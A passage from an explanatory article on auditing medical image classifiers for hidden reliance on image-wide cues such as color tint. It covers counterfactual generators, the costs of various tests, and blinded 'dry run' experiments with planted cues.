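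A generator's unintended changes could do the most harm when they affect color. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, used a generator with seven controls, one for each sign on a checklist that doctors use for melanoma. Before they corrected it, 78.5% to 84.8% of its pictures had outlying colors. Adjusting the random noise from which the generator starts reduced this to between 6.6% and 13.3%. An inspector using the uncorrected version could easily have blamed a classifier for responding to a tint that the generator had added. Four of the seven controls mainly changed their intended sign, but even these also changed others.

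*RoentMod* (2025) reports that earlier tools for editing chest X-rays had other limits. Some added details that did not belong in the image. RadEdit relies on hand-drawn masks to keep its changes in the right area, which would not help with a property of the whole image. PRISM can edit only the findings listed in its training data, and these are unlikely to include scanner brightness.

### How much must the inspector suspect?

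All these tests need some idea of what to look for, but the amount varies a lot.

| Test | What the inspector must supply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | Nothing beyond ordinary test pictures | Time to look, and a second test to confirm |
| Generated counterfactuals | A generator that can vary the cue | Building and checking the generator |
| Influential training pictures | A test picture that has the cue | Access to the training data |
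| Suppression | The kind of feature, such as color | One extra run per picture and feature |
| Adding or removing the cue | The cue, or a short list of candidates | One extra run per picture and change |
| Concept scores | The cue and example pictures of it | Collecting examples, access to activations |

Having to suspect a cue before testing for it is less of a problem when the cue is image-wide. Cameras and scanners vary in a limited number of familiar ways, including color, brightness, contrast, sharpness and noise, whereas nobody could list every object that might appear in the corner of a photograph. An inspector who has noticed nothing odd could still change each of those five properties at three strengths in both directions, which makes 30 changes. For 300 photographs, that takes 9,000 runs of the classifier, plus 300 for the originals.

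Such a list would still miss an unusual texture or a combination of properties. Tools that don't need a cue named in advance haven't solved this problem, since feature synthesis failed on planted styles. Wavelet heatmaps separate coarse changes from fine ones, but Kasmi and colleagues did not test them on a planted cue.

### A dry run

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", which tries an explanation method on a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature. To test the method on a tint, a developer could label the skin photographs at random, warm the color of every picture labeled "diseased", and train the same kind of network as the real one. High accuracy on new photographs would guarantee that the network uses the tint. But this is an easy version of the task, because the network has nothing else to use and the heatmap has no bright lesion to draw a viewer's attention away from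 the tint.

A harder version keeps the true labels. In half of the networks the tint predicts the disease during training, and in the other half it is equally common in both classes. The developer confirms the difference by adding the tint to images and counting how many answers change. A colleague who doesn't know which network is which then looks at heatmaps from ten pairs and picks the network in each pair that relies on the tint. Someone guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. If the colleague can't do better than chance, heatmaps from this method aren't evidence that the real model ignores tints. If she can, she should also name the cue, since noticing that two maps differ is easier than recognizing a tint.

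This version takes 20 training runs for one cue, and the result applies only to that cue at that strength. A planted tint may also be cruder than one from a real camera. Zhou and colleagues suggest that image generators could eventually supply more realistic features for such tests.

Rahman and colleagues did an approximate trial run of their melanoma audit, using classifiers with a known target among the checklist's signs. In their original controls, other properties varied along with the target, and the audit failed the rule they had set in advance. After they matched the controls on the generator's own labels, the audit found the target in all 16 cases, while concept vectors found it in 11. The audit also found the target in all 12 cases with labels from a second evaluator, though these covered only three of the signs.
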